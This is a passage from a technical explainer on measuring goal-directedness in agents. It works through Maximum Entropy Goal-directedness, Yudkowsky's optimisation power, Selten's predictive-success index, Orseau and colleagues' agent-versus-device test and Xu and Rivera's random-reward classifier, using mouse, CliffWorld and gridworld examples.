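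When the utility function is unknown, adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance no longer makes a difference. If a mouse gets the cheese only 20% of the time, the observer can suppose that it wants to avoid the cheese and is fairly good at doing so.

Adding functions to the class can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a score means little without the class it came from. A larger class also makes it easier to mistake luck for a goal, because it has more ways to fit chance results. Suppose an observer watches a mouse that chooses at random for ten trials, then fits its preference and β to the results. The mouse will usually get the cheese more or fewer than five times, and any such difference produces a positive score. The estimate therefore averages about 0.05 nats per trial, although the true value is zero. The usual remedy in statistics is to fit the utility function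 to one set of recordings and score it on another.

### Searching with a neural network

Most classes do not reduce to three cases, so MacDermott and colleagues search them by gradual adjustment, in what they call Algorithm 2. The class has adjustable parameters, θ. In their experiments it was a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units that assigned a utility to each state. The algorithm starts with some θ and β and repeats three steps:

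1. Run soft value iteration with the current utility function and β to get a forecast of the agent's behaviour.
2. Adjust β as in Algorithm 1.
3. Change θ in the direction

$$g_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta U\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\nabla_\theta U\right]$$

The gradient ∇θU gives the direction in θ that increases the utility. The third step roughly raises the utility of states that the observed agent visits more often than forecast, and lowers the utility of those it visits less often. Suppose a mouse goes to the left square 90% of the time and the right square 10%. If both squares start with equal utility, the forecast is 50% for each. The mouse goes left more often than forecast, so the left square's utility rises and the right one's falls. This continues until the forecast is also 90% left, when the score is 0.37 nats.

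In this step, the published pseudocode mistakenly adds the change to β instead of to θ. It also leaves out a factor of β, since the exact slope is g_θ multiplied by β. While β is positive, this omission affects only the size of the step.

Unlike the search for β alone, a search with a neural network can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the true maximum. The utility function it finds is still in the class, so the true maximum is at least that function's score. The algorithm therefore gives a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG.

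The neural network search can fall visibly short of the maximum. In a gridworld of 40 squares with a single goal square, MacDermott and colleagues measured an optimal policy at 37.8 nats against the true reward, while the search averaged 34.3 over several runs. A network of that size should be able to represent the true reward on 40 squares. If it can, the maximum over the reward functions it can represent is at least 37.8, and the search failed to find it.

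If researchers estimate the soft values from samples, the result is only approximately a lower bound, because estimation errors could push it above the true maximum.

### Choosing the variables

The choice of target variables can affect the score more than the agent's behaviour does. The table shows the scores of five mice, in nats, for three choices of target variables. In the last column, the utility function can be any function of the mouse's move and the cheese's location.

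| Mouse | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Target: where it ends up | Target: its own move and the cheese's location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gets it 80% of the time on either side | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always gets it on the left, 60% of the time on the right | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

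A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on the left and on the right equally often, so an observer who records only its final position would find no sign of a goal. The mouse that always turns left scores zero on cheese and the maximum on position. Both mice get the maximum in the last column, as would a mouse following any other fixed rule.

Scoring a language model on its own text produces the same effect as in the last column. The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and may have 100,000 to choose from each time. If it always gives the same reply to a given prompt, some utility function over the text rewards exactly that reply, and the model scores ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, for every token. It would get this maximum score whether the reply was a careful plan or one word repeated a thousand times. MacDermott and colleagues accept that such a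 score would not be very insightful.

Leaving the actions out of the target doesn't always solve the problem, because other variables can contain the same information. In the mouse's grid, the move can be inferred exactly from the final position, so a utility for being on the left is equivalent to a utility for turning left. The agent that stays in its room becomes easy to fit again if the state includes its starting room, since a utility function can then reward ending in the same room.

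Yet some goals can't be detected without that sort of context. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when an agent follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction. For example, a mouse might be trained to run to whichever side a lamp lights up, with each side equally likely. It would score 0 on its final position alone but 0.69 on its final position and the lamp together. The formula doesn't determine which context is a plausible part of a goal and which only helps to fit the behaviour, so the observer has to decide. Choosing the variables before seeing the behaviour is probably the best protection against including context that only improves the fit.

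The score also depends on how much detail the target includes. Suppose a mouse can run to any of four corners and always runs to the north-east one. If the target is the exact corner, the mouse scores ln 4, or 1.39. If the target is only whether the mouse went north or south, the best forecast splits its probability equally between the two northern corners, and the score falls to 0.69.

A low score may mean that the agent has no goal, that its goal concerns something nobody measured, or that the search missed the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean the agent isn't goal-directed.

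### Means that look like ends

An observer may suspect that an agent is pursuing a distant outcome, such as one next year, but be unable to wait for it. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues sometimes makes waiting unnecessary. If everything that connects the agent's decisions with the outcome passes through some intermediate state, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for that state as for the outcome. They call the intermediate state a pseudo-terminal goal because the agent's behaviour makes it look like a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else.

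Suppose a mouse can press a lever that opens a hatch. Cheese falls out of an open hatch nine times in ten, and never out of a closed one. The observer hypothesises that the mouse values cheese at +1 and no cheese at −1. An open hatch is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, and a closed one −1. If the observer treats these two numbers as a utility function for the hatch itself, every policy has the same expected utility as it had for cheese. The forecasts and the score are therefore also the same.

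The proof does this in general. For any utility function over the outcome *t*, it builds one over the intermediate state *s*:

$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)$$

Every forecast that comes from a utility function over the outcome also comes from one over the intermediate state, so the maximum over the intermediate state can't be lower than the maximum over the outcome.

A mouse can score higher on the position of the hatch than on cheese. Suppose it can leave the hatch closed, open it halfway or open it fully, and cheese falls equally often from a half-open hatch and a fully open one. A mouse that always opens the hatch fully scores ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 on cheese, because opening it halfway would have produced cheese just as often. It scores ln 3 = 1.10 on the position of the hatch, because a utility function over positions can favour fully open above the other two.

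The theorem requires the intermediate state to d-separate the decisions from the outcome, which means blocking every path between them in the causal diagram, including any path through a common cause. In the original grid, the mouse's final position comes between its move and the cheese but doesn't meet this condition, because the cheese's location influences both which way the mouse goes and whether going that way succeeds. The mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 on cheese but 0 on position. Unlike the mouse at the lever, which wants the hatch open on every trial, this mouse wants to be on the left on some trials and on the right on others, so being on the left doesn't look like a goal.

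MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This holds only if the observer's description of tomorrow includes every route by which the agent's decisions affect next week. For example, a recommender that influences its users partly through their friends might score low for tomorrow if the description covers only the users.

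The converse of the theorem also doesn't hold. A high score for tomorrow is no evidence that the agent cares about next week. Scores tend to rise as the target gets closer to the agent's own actions, and when the target is the actions themselves, any regular behaviour gets the maximum. The score also can't show whether the mouse opens the hatch to get cheese or because it likes open hatches. Moving the cheese from the hatch to somewhere else would reveal the difference. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that, in some environments, AI agents that mistake a person's instrumental goals for terminal ones produce highly undesirable outcomes.

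## How do task difficulty and the size of the goal change the score?

An agent's score depends on its task as well as on the variables the observer chooses. A perfect agent usually scores lower when more of the available moves reach the goal. This effect is easiest to calculate for an agent that makes a single choice.

### One choice among ten

Suppose a mouse chooses one of *n* holes, and *m* of them contain cheese. The observer's hypothesis gives +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, so all the holes with cheese are equally good and all the empty ones equally bad. A soft-optimal forecast that the mouse will succeed with probability *q* therefore splits *q* equally among the holes with cheese, and 1 − *q* equally among the empty ones. If the mouse actually succeeds with probability *p*, the forecast with *q* = *p* has the best average score. Subtracting the score of a uniform guess leaves

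$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=p\,\ln\frac{p}{m/n}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m/n}$$

The fraction m/n is the chance rate, which is how often a random mouse would succeed. The whole expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mouse's success rate from chance. It is zero when the mouse does exactly as well as chance and grows as the success rate moves away from chance in either direction. MacDermott and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows directly from their definition.

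The table gives the scores in nats for a mouse with ten holes to choose from.

| Success rate | 1 hole has cheese | 3 holes | 5 holes | 9 holes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

A mouse that always finds cheese scores 2.30 if one of ten holes has it, 0.69 if five do, and 0 if all ten do. The size of the goal matters even more when the mouse makes mistakes. With a 60% success rate, it scores 0.75 when chance is 10% but only 0.02 when chance is 50%. An observer who wants odds of 100 to 1 against random choice would need about 6 trials in the first case and about 230 in the second. If nine holes have cheese, a 60% success rate is worse than chance. The mouse then scores 0.31, but this is evidence that it avoids cheese, and the signed version of the measure would give −0.31.

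A task is difficult in this sense only if few of the available choices succeed; unreliable results don't make it difficult. Suppose one lever delivers cheese 51% of the time and another 49%. A mouse that always presses the better lever scores 0.69, just as it would if the levers worked 100% and 0% of the time, because MEG scores the mouse's choices, not whether it happens to get cheese. The formula above uses success rates, so it holds only when the choice determines the outcome.

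The difficulty of working out the right choice affects the score only through the success rate. Harder questions may cause more mistakes, as harder tasks do for language model agents, but they don't change the chance rate. A multiple-choice test with ten options has a chance rate of 10% whether the question is 2 + 2 or a difficult integral.

### An agent with a favourite part of the goal

Suppose five of the ten holes have cheese and the mouse always goes to the same one of the five. The mouse scores 0.69 when measured against the true reward. If an observer instead infers a narrower utility function, with +1 for that hole and −1 for all the others, the score is 2.30. The mouse is equally determined in both cases, but the narrower function gives a higher score because it also predicts which hole with cheese the mouse will choose.

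A mouse that spreads its choices evenly over the five holes scores 0.69 on the true reward, and no other utility function gives it more. For a single choice, if the utility function can assign any number to each hole, the gap between the two scores is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}-\mathrm{MEG}_U=p\,(\ln m-H_{\text{goal}})+(1-p)\,(\ln(n-m)-H_{\text{rest}})$$

Here H_goal is the entropy of the mouse's choice among the holes with cheese, given that it picks one of them, and H_rest is the same for the empty holes. For the mouse with a favourite hole, p is 1 and H_goal is 0, so the gap is ln 5 = 1.61. A large gap can therefore come from a habit that doesn't reduce the agent's true reward, and need not mean that the agent is working against that reward.

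### Goal size in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the effect of goal size in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff occupies the top row between them. Each step on the goal earns +10, each step on the cliff −10, and each step anywhere else −1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up, towards the cliff. A good route therefore goes down, across at a safe distance from the cliff, and back up.

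The agent's run continues after it reaches the goal. MacDermott and colleagues adapted their algorithm from the imitation software library, whose tutorial, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a CliffWorld only 7 squares wide. Every run in the tutorial lasts 40 steps, and a skilled agent earns a reward of about 325 by spending most of them on the goal. The agent's behaviour after it arrives therefore also affects its score.

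To make the task easier, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region to a length of 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and the last column. They measured an optimal agent for each version of the reward. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs of the neural network search.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
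| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score falls by more than half between lengths 1 and 3, even though every agent performs its task perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a reward, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. Adding cheese to more of the ten holes has the same effect.

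The unknown-utility score hardly changes as the goal region grows. To explain this, MacDermott and colleagues plotted how much time the optimal agent spends on each square for goal regions of length 1 and 4. Even in the larger region, the agent consistently heads for the same small part, the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits the behaviour just as well as the true reward does, and fewer policies do well on it, so it gives a higher score.

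This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Under the true reward, the agent already has a reason to head for the nearest goal squares, since it loses 11 points for every step of delay. The narrower function probably gains most of its advantage after the agent arrives, when the true reward is the same for every move that stays inside the region. The plots also show only where the agent goes, not which utility function the network learned. In imitation's tutorial, the learned reward differed considerably from the true one but led to almost the same movements. The learned reward was nearly as high on the squares below the goal as on the goal itself, because the wind would eventually blow the agent up to the goal.

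MacDermott and colleagues write that the known-utility score decreased as the task became easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at length 4. Calculating this score involves no random starting point, so the rise is not noise from training a network. Enlarging a goal can raise the score. Suppose a mouse makes two moves, each either up or right, and gets +1 for each move that ends on a square with cheese. If the only cheese is one square up and one square right of the start, both first moves are equally good, and a perfect mouse scores 0.69. If the square directly above the start also has cheese, the tie is broken, only "up, then right" is optimal, and a perfect mouse scores 1.39. Perhaps the goal squares added at length 4 of CliffWorld also broke a tie, but that is conjecture.

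At length 1, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, probably because the search did not find the best utility function. The search's results also varied most at this length. It may have missed the best function at the other lengths too, but the known-utility scores there are too low to show whether it did.

### Mistakes in CliffWorld

In their other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept CliffWorld's original reward and varied how often the agent made mistakes. They measured epsilon-greedy agents, which act at random with probability ε, at nine values of ε. The table shows six of those values.

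| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent acts more randomly. MacDermott and colleagues expected this, because an agent that acts mostly at random doesn't appear to pursue any goal. On this reward, the known-utility score falls from 37.8 for a perfect agent to only 2.4 for an agent with 10% random actions (ε = 0.1). They do not comment on the size of this drop.

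A rough calculation suggests that the score should be about ten times higher. If every step offers four moves, one of which is best, and the agent makes a wrong move 10% of the time, the single-choice formula gives 0.95 nats per step. This is 69% of the 1.39 nats for a perfect agent, and 69% of 37.8 is about 26. The unknown-utility score is very close to this, at 26.1.

One possible explanation is that the true reward predicts the wrong kind of mistakes. A soft-optimal agent seldom steps onto the cliff because the penalty is large, while an epsilon-greedy agent does so as often as it makes any other mistake. But this difference has little effect on the score for a single choice. If four moves are worth +10, −1, −1 and −10, and the agent's 10% of mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong moves, the true reward still scores 0.91 of the possible 0.95 nats. Another possible explanation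 is that the search failed to find the best β. For a perfect agent the best β is infinite, so overshooting does no harm, but for an agent that makes mistakes the search has to find a specific finite value. This explanation seems more likely, though the published results do not show which is correct.

The known-utility score also rises slightly between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9. This rise would be odd under the standard definition of epsilon-greedy, in which the agent keeps getting closer to random until ε reaches 1. It would make sense if the random action were always wrong, as in Orseau and colleagues' definition. With four moves, such an agent is exactly random at ε = 0.75 and worse than random above that. Most of the unknown-utility scores also support this explanation. At ε = 0.5, the rough calculation gives 3.9 if the random action is always wrong and 8.5 if it can be the best one, and the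 reported score is 2.9. At ε = 0.9, however, the calculation for an always-wrong random action gives 2.0, far above the reported 0.091, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

### Longer tasks and normalisation

The single-choice formula also works for a series of moves if the outcome of each move is certain and only success or failure at the end matters. The options are then whole sequences of moves. A maze with ten forks, each with two branches, has 1,024 routes. If one of them leads to cheese, a mouse that always finds it scores ln 1,024 = 6.93, ten times as much as a perfect mouse with one two-way choice. A mouse that finds the cheese only half the time scores 2.77, still four times as much as the perfect mouse with one choice.

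The score is correct as a measure of evidence, because a mouse moving at random would almost never find the cheese in the maze. But nobody would conclude that the mouse that fails half the time wants the cheese four times as much. An observer could normalise the score in at least two ways to compare agents across tasks.

One way to adjust for task difficulty is to divide the score by its ceiling, the sum of ln |A_t| over all decisions. The mouse that solves the maze half the time then gets 0.40, and the perfect mouse with one choice gets 1. The size of the goal still matters. When five out of ten holes have cheese, a mouse that always finds some gets only 0.30. The result also depends on what the observer counts as part of the task. If the maze ended with ten more forks that didn't affect the outcome, the ceiling would double and the 0.40 would become 0.20.

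The observer could instead divide by the score of an optimal agent on the same task. Every optimal agent would then get 1, however large its goal. In CliffWorld, all four known-utility scores for different goal lengths would become 1, and the effect that MacDermott and colleagues found would disappear. The score would also no longer reflect that an easy success is weak evidence. A mouse that always finds cheese when nine holes out of ten have it would get 1, although a random mouse would usually find cheese too. Goal size would still affect the scores of imperfect agents. A mouse with a 60% success rate would get 0.33 when one hole in ten has cheese and 0.03 when five do.

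MacDermott and colleagues leave MEG unnormalised, which seems better for judging whether the agent has the goal at all. For comparing agents on different tasks, a normalised score is easier to read, as long as the reader also knows the chance rate.

### Optimisation power in bits

Correcting for chance with a logarithm is an older idea than MEG. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target an agent hits. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

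$$\text{optimisation power}=-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

An outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities scores about 20 bits, and one in the best trillionth about 40. If some outcomes are more likely than others without any optimisation, the observer weights each one by its likelihood.

A mouse that picks the one hole out of ten with cheese scores 3.32 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, which equals the 2.30 nats that MEG gives a mouse that always succeeds. The two measures differ for a mouse that sometimes fails, because Yudkowsky's measure gives a failure 0 bits and takes nothing away from earlier successes. A random mouse averages 0.33 bits when one hole has cheese and 0.50 when five do, while its MEG is zero. If there are very many outcomes and no two are equally good, a random agent averages about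 1.44 bits. Yudkowsky's measure describes one outcome, so an observer who wants to know about the agent has to allow for luck separately. Yudkowsky also mentions a version closer to MEG, which rates a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans.

Yudkowsky argues that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence that something optimised it. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader objects that this repeats a fallacy about p-values, which give the probability that chance would produce a result at least as extreme. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. MEG avoids part of this problem because it compares the probabilities of what the agent actually did. But its forecasts cover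 every level of competence, so the 10-bit outcome would still be attributed to a weak agent.

Another commenter, Toby, compares two tasks for a program that outputs 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all zeros or all ones succeeds, and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more files qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though most people would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task would be harder for someone who tried random solutions without understanding the test. It seems easy because people immediately think of a short program that solves it, and he thinks a measure of impressiveness must account for that separately. MEG doesn't account for it either, so a program that always prints zeros would score 6.9 million nats for the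 first goal.

By contrast, the maximum score is low when the goal is easy to reach by chance. A commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power its checks that the coin is gone. It still scores no more than about 1 bit. This low maximum limits what the score can show about how hard an agent is trying or how dangerous its methods are.

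Both measures also depend on which possibilities the observer includes. Another objection in the comments is that enlarging a search often makes it no harder. A search for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome is probably just as hard over all programs under 10 gigabytes as over all programs under 1, but the larger space adds an enormous number of bits. Likewise, if the mouse has 1,000 holes instead of 10 and still only one has cheese, the maximum MEG rises from 2.30 to 6.91, even if the mouse can smell the cheese from anywhere.

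Running a puzzle-solving robot twice produces twice as many bits, so a commenter suggests dividing by the number of runs. Under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway asks whether the measure should be a rate, in bits per second, but objects that a desk calculator would then become more intelligent if someone sped it up a billionfold.

Yudkowsky's treatment of unknown preferences subtracts the evidence needed to infer what a mind wants, and counts only the remainder as support for the hypothesis that a mind is at work. Unknown-utility MEG makes no such subtraction. The mouse that always picks the same hole gains 2.30 nats per trial from the narrower utility function. Specifying one hole out of ten also takes ln 10 = 2.30 nats, so nothing is left after a single trial. After 20 trials, 43.7 nats remain, compared with 13.9 for the true reward with five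 holes, so the narrower function clearly scores higher even after the subtraction.

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) asked whether a theory of optimisation could start from preferences or utilities, as Claude Shannon's theory of information starts from probabilities. They presented evidence against this. MEG, published a year later, instead uses information theory to score predictions of the agent's actions.

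### Selten's index

Economists have a similar problem when they test theories of behaviour, because a theory that allows almost anything will almost always be right. The economist Reinhard Selten and a colleague, Krischker, proposed a simple correction in 1983, for experiments in which players bargain over forming coalitions. It applies to theories that name a set of outcomes without saying how likely each one is:

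$$\text{predictive success}=r-a$$

The hit rate *r* is the share of observations that fall within the set, and the area *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that the set covers. If the theory is that the mouse wants cheese, *r* is the mouse's success rate and *a* is the chance rate. The table compares the three measures for a mouse with ten holes, with MEG in nats and the average optimisation power in bits.

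| Success rate | Chance rate | MEG | Optimisation power | Selten's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Selten's index is zero at chance, negative below it, and never exceeds 1, so it needs no further normalisation. But it barely distinguishes hard tasks from very hard ones. If the chance rate falls from 10% to 1%, the index of a perfect mouse rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, while its MEG doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. The index also gives 0.10 both to a mouse that succeeds 60% of the time when chance is 50% and to one that succeeds 11% of the time when chance is 1%. The second mouse's MEG is 0.17, more than eight times the first's.

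In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, Selten (1989) compares *r* − *a* with two rivals, *r*/*a* and (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). He proves that the only measures satisfying a set of plausible requirements are *r* − *a* and those that always rank theories in the same order as it does. For a single choice, MEG also depends only on *r* and *a*, but it ranks some cases differently, so it must violate at least one of those requirements. The rankings differ because the measures have different purposes. *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* contrasts measures of fit based on probabilities, such as the likelihood of the data, with Selten's measure, which is based on a deterministic theory. MEG is based on probabilities, and its forecasts specify how often the agent will fail.

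Selten also asks which set of outcomes would score highest on each measure if the true probabilities were known. This matters in practice to an observer who wants to infer a goal region from behaviour. Suppose the mouse goes to hole A 50% of the time, to hole B 30% of the time, and to each of the other eight 2.5% of the time. The difference *r* − *a* rises whenever the observer adds a hole that the mouse chooses more often than chance, so it is highest for A and B together, at 0.60. The ratio *r*/*a* is 5 for A alone and 4 for A and B, so an observer using it would leave out B, which the mouse visits three times as often as chance. The third measure, (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), is 0.75 for A and B, and stays at 0.75 if the observer adds up to seven of the other holes. MEG, like *r* − *a*, is higher in this case for the hypothesis that the mouse wants A or B (0.83 nats) than for the hypothesis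 that it wants only A (0.51 nats).

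## Can a goal-directed agent be told apart from a mere mechanism?

MEG, optimisation power and Selten's index all compare a goal with chance, but many things without goals also behave non-randomly. A falling stone reaches the ground much sooner than a random walk would. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure an organism's intelligence by how many times more work a random walk would need to solve the same problem, on a logarithmic scale. They find that even simple organisms, such as flatworms regrowing their heads, are between 200 and a sextillion times more efficient than a random search. These figures show that the behaviour is far from random, but not that a goal explains it better than chemistry does.

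A more demanding test is to compare the goal with a mechanism and judge which is the more likely explanation of the behaviour. The result depends a good deal on which goals and mechanisms the observer considers, and how likely each one is before the behaviour is observed.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues give two ways to describe any system that turns inputs into outputs. A device description gives the probability of each output directly, based on past inputs and outputs. An agent description gives a utility function, and the observer has to work out which outputs would serve it.

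Examples from Dennett illustrate the difference between an agent and a mere mechanism. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a stone follows a parabola, so physics is the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat if the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". The go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. Strictly, the network only reacts to the board, but a list of its internal numbers would be far longer than the description "it wants to win at go".

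The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to test, so the method averages over all of them:

$$M_d=\sum_d w_d\,P(\text{behaviour}\mid d),\qquad M_g=\sum_u w_u\,P(\text{behaviour}\mid u)$$

The prior weights *w* add up to 1 for the devices *d* and also for the utility functions *u*. Orseau and colleagues consider agents and devices equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

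A utility function that rewards whatever the system did does not help here, because the observer has to give it a weight before seeing the behaviour. If a system makes 25 moves with four options each, there are 4²⁵ such functions, one for each possible sequence of moves. If the observer gives them equal prior weight, together they predict the behaviour no better than a uniform guess.

### A mouse at eight sites

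Suppose cheese appears once at each of eight sites, and at each site a mouse can make two moves, one of which leads to the cheese. The only agent hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Orseau and colleagues treat all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of *k* right moves in *T* trials, in a particular order, is then

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}$$

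The device hypothesis is a table with a separate entry for each site, and each entry gives an unknown probability for each move. At a site the observer hasn't seen before, each of the two moves has a probability of ½. The mouse's moves at eight new sites therefore have a likelihood of 1/256, whatever they are.

| Behaviour | Likelihood if agent | Likelihood if device | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
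| Right at all 8 sites | 1/9 | 1/256 | 28 to 1 for agent |
| Right at 7 sites | 1/72 | 1/256 | 3.6 to 1 for agent |
| Right at 6 sites | 1/252 | 1/256 | Even |
| Right at 4 sites | 1/630 | 1/256 | 2.5 to 1 for device |
| Right 8 times at one site | 1/9 | 1/9 | Even |

The goal hypothesis predicts the mouse's move better when the cheese is at a new site, because it already makes one move more probable there, while the observer has to estimate each entry in the table separately. If the cheese never moves, the observer can estimate the table's entry for that site as quickly as the goal hypothesis's error rate, and the odds stay even however many trials there are. The observer therefore learns more by moving the cheese than by repeating trials with it in the same place.

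A mouse that goes the wrong way at all eight sites also gets odds of 28 to 1, because the starting assumption is that an error rate near 100% is as likely as one near 0. Like unsigned MEG, this method counts reliable failure as a sign of a goal.

The odds in favour of an agent shrink if the observer considers better devices. "Turn towards the smell of cheese" is a simple reactive rule that works at every site. If this rule has half of the devices' prior weight and the same allowance for errors, the odds cannot exceed 2 to 1, even if the mouse gets the cheese in a million trials.

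### Results in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered react only to the triangle's last move and to what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. Even so, there are more than 10¹⁴ such devices, not counting those that make mistakes. The agents they considered each want one of the four balloons, and each balloon has a prior weight of ¼.

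The table gives the penalty for each description, which is its logarithmic score in nats with the minus sign removed. The lower penalty wins.

| Behaviour | Device penalty | Agent penalty | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
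| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | At least 30 million to 1 for device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the wall-follower, the penalties differ by 25.5 nats, but Orseau and colleagues report a difference of 17.2 nats, which gives the lower odds in the table.

These odds show how sure the observer should be that the triangle is an agent, not how goal-directed it is. The triangle that took a detour to the blue balloon gets much higher odds than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon, because a long, clumsy run can provide more evidence of a goal than a short, perfect one. With enough data, the probability of being an agent usually approaches 0 or 1.

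This method classifies the random triangle as probably a device, but only because it compares just two descriptions. A uniform guess would have had a penalty of 138.6, lower than that of either description.

The wall-follower was classed as a device partly because of which goals the test included. Orseau and colleagues mention that an observer might think it wants to avoid walls, but all four goals in the test were balloons. Similarly, the triangle that changed goals counted as an agent only because they allowed for agents that switch goals. Without switching, the agent penalty was 92.1, and the device description would have been strongly favoured.

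### Priors over all possible mechanisms

Instead of choosing a list of devices by hand, an observer could consider every device that a computer program can describe. Orseau and colleagues suggest Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is a simplicity prior, since every extra bit halves the weight.

However, one of these programs is an interpreter that takes a utility function and works out the best action. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, though the description is longer by the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter adds *c* bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1. The size of *c* depends on the programming language. In a language with planning built in, *c* could be so small that no behaviour would ever be strong evidence of an agent.

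Orseau and colleagues also consider the speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. This prior penalises device descriptions for the time spent planning, but not agent descriptions. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest counting each bit of the utility function twice to compensate. That may give sensible results, but we could not determine whether two is the right number by observing the system.

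### Random rewards instead of a list of goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw goals at random instead of listing them. They compare three ways of producing a policy:

- **Uniform policy sampling (UPS)** picks one action at random for each state. The agent then always takes that action there, unlike an agent with the uniform policy, which chooses afresh each time.
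- **Uniform reward sampling (URS)** gives every state or every move a random reward, then finds a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
- **Uniform sparsity sampling (USS)** does the same, but gives rewards to only some of the states or moves and leaves the rest at or near zero.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is a likelihood ratio, such as

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{URS})}{P(\pi\mid\text{UPS})}$$

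For example, suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and at each step an agent can stay where it is or switch rooms. It has four fixed policies: always go to A, always go to B, always stay, or always switch. UPS produces each a quarter of the time. If reward depends only on which room the agent is in, one room is better than the other, so URS produces "always go to A" and "always go to B" half the time each. These two policies score ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, while "always stay" and "always switch" score 0.

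If the rewards are for moves instead, staying is sometimes optimal, because both staying moves may happen to have high rewards, so its score is above zero. Any fixed policy then fits some reward function, but it scores high only if many random reward functions lead to it. An agent with an unusual goal therefore scores low if few random reward functions lead to its policy, however single-minded it is.

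Calculating the ratio exactly would mean going through every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera instead generate policies in two of the three ways, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to predict which way produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *p* of coming from URS, G is *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, a probability of 80% gives a G of 4.

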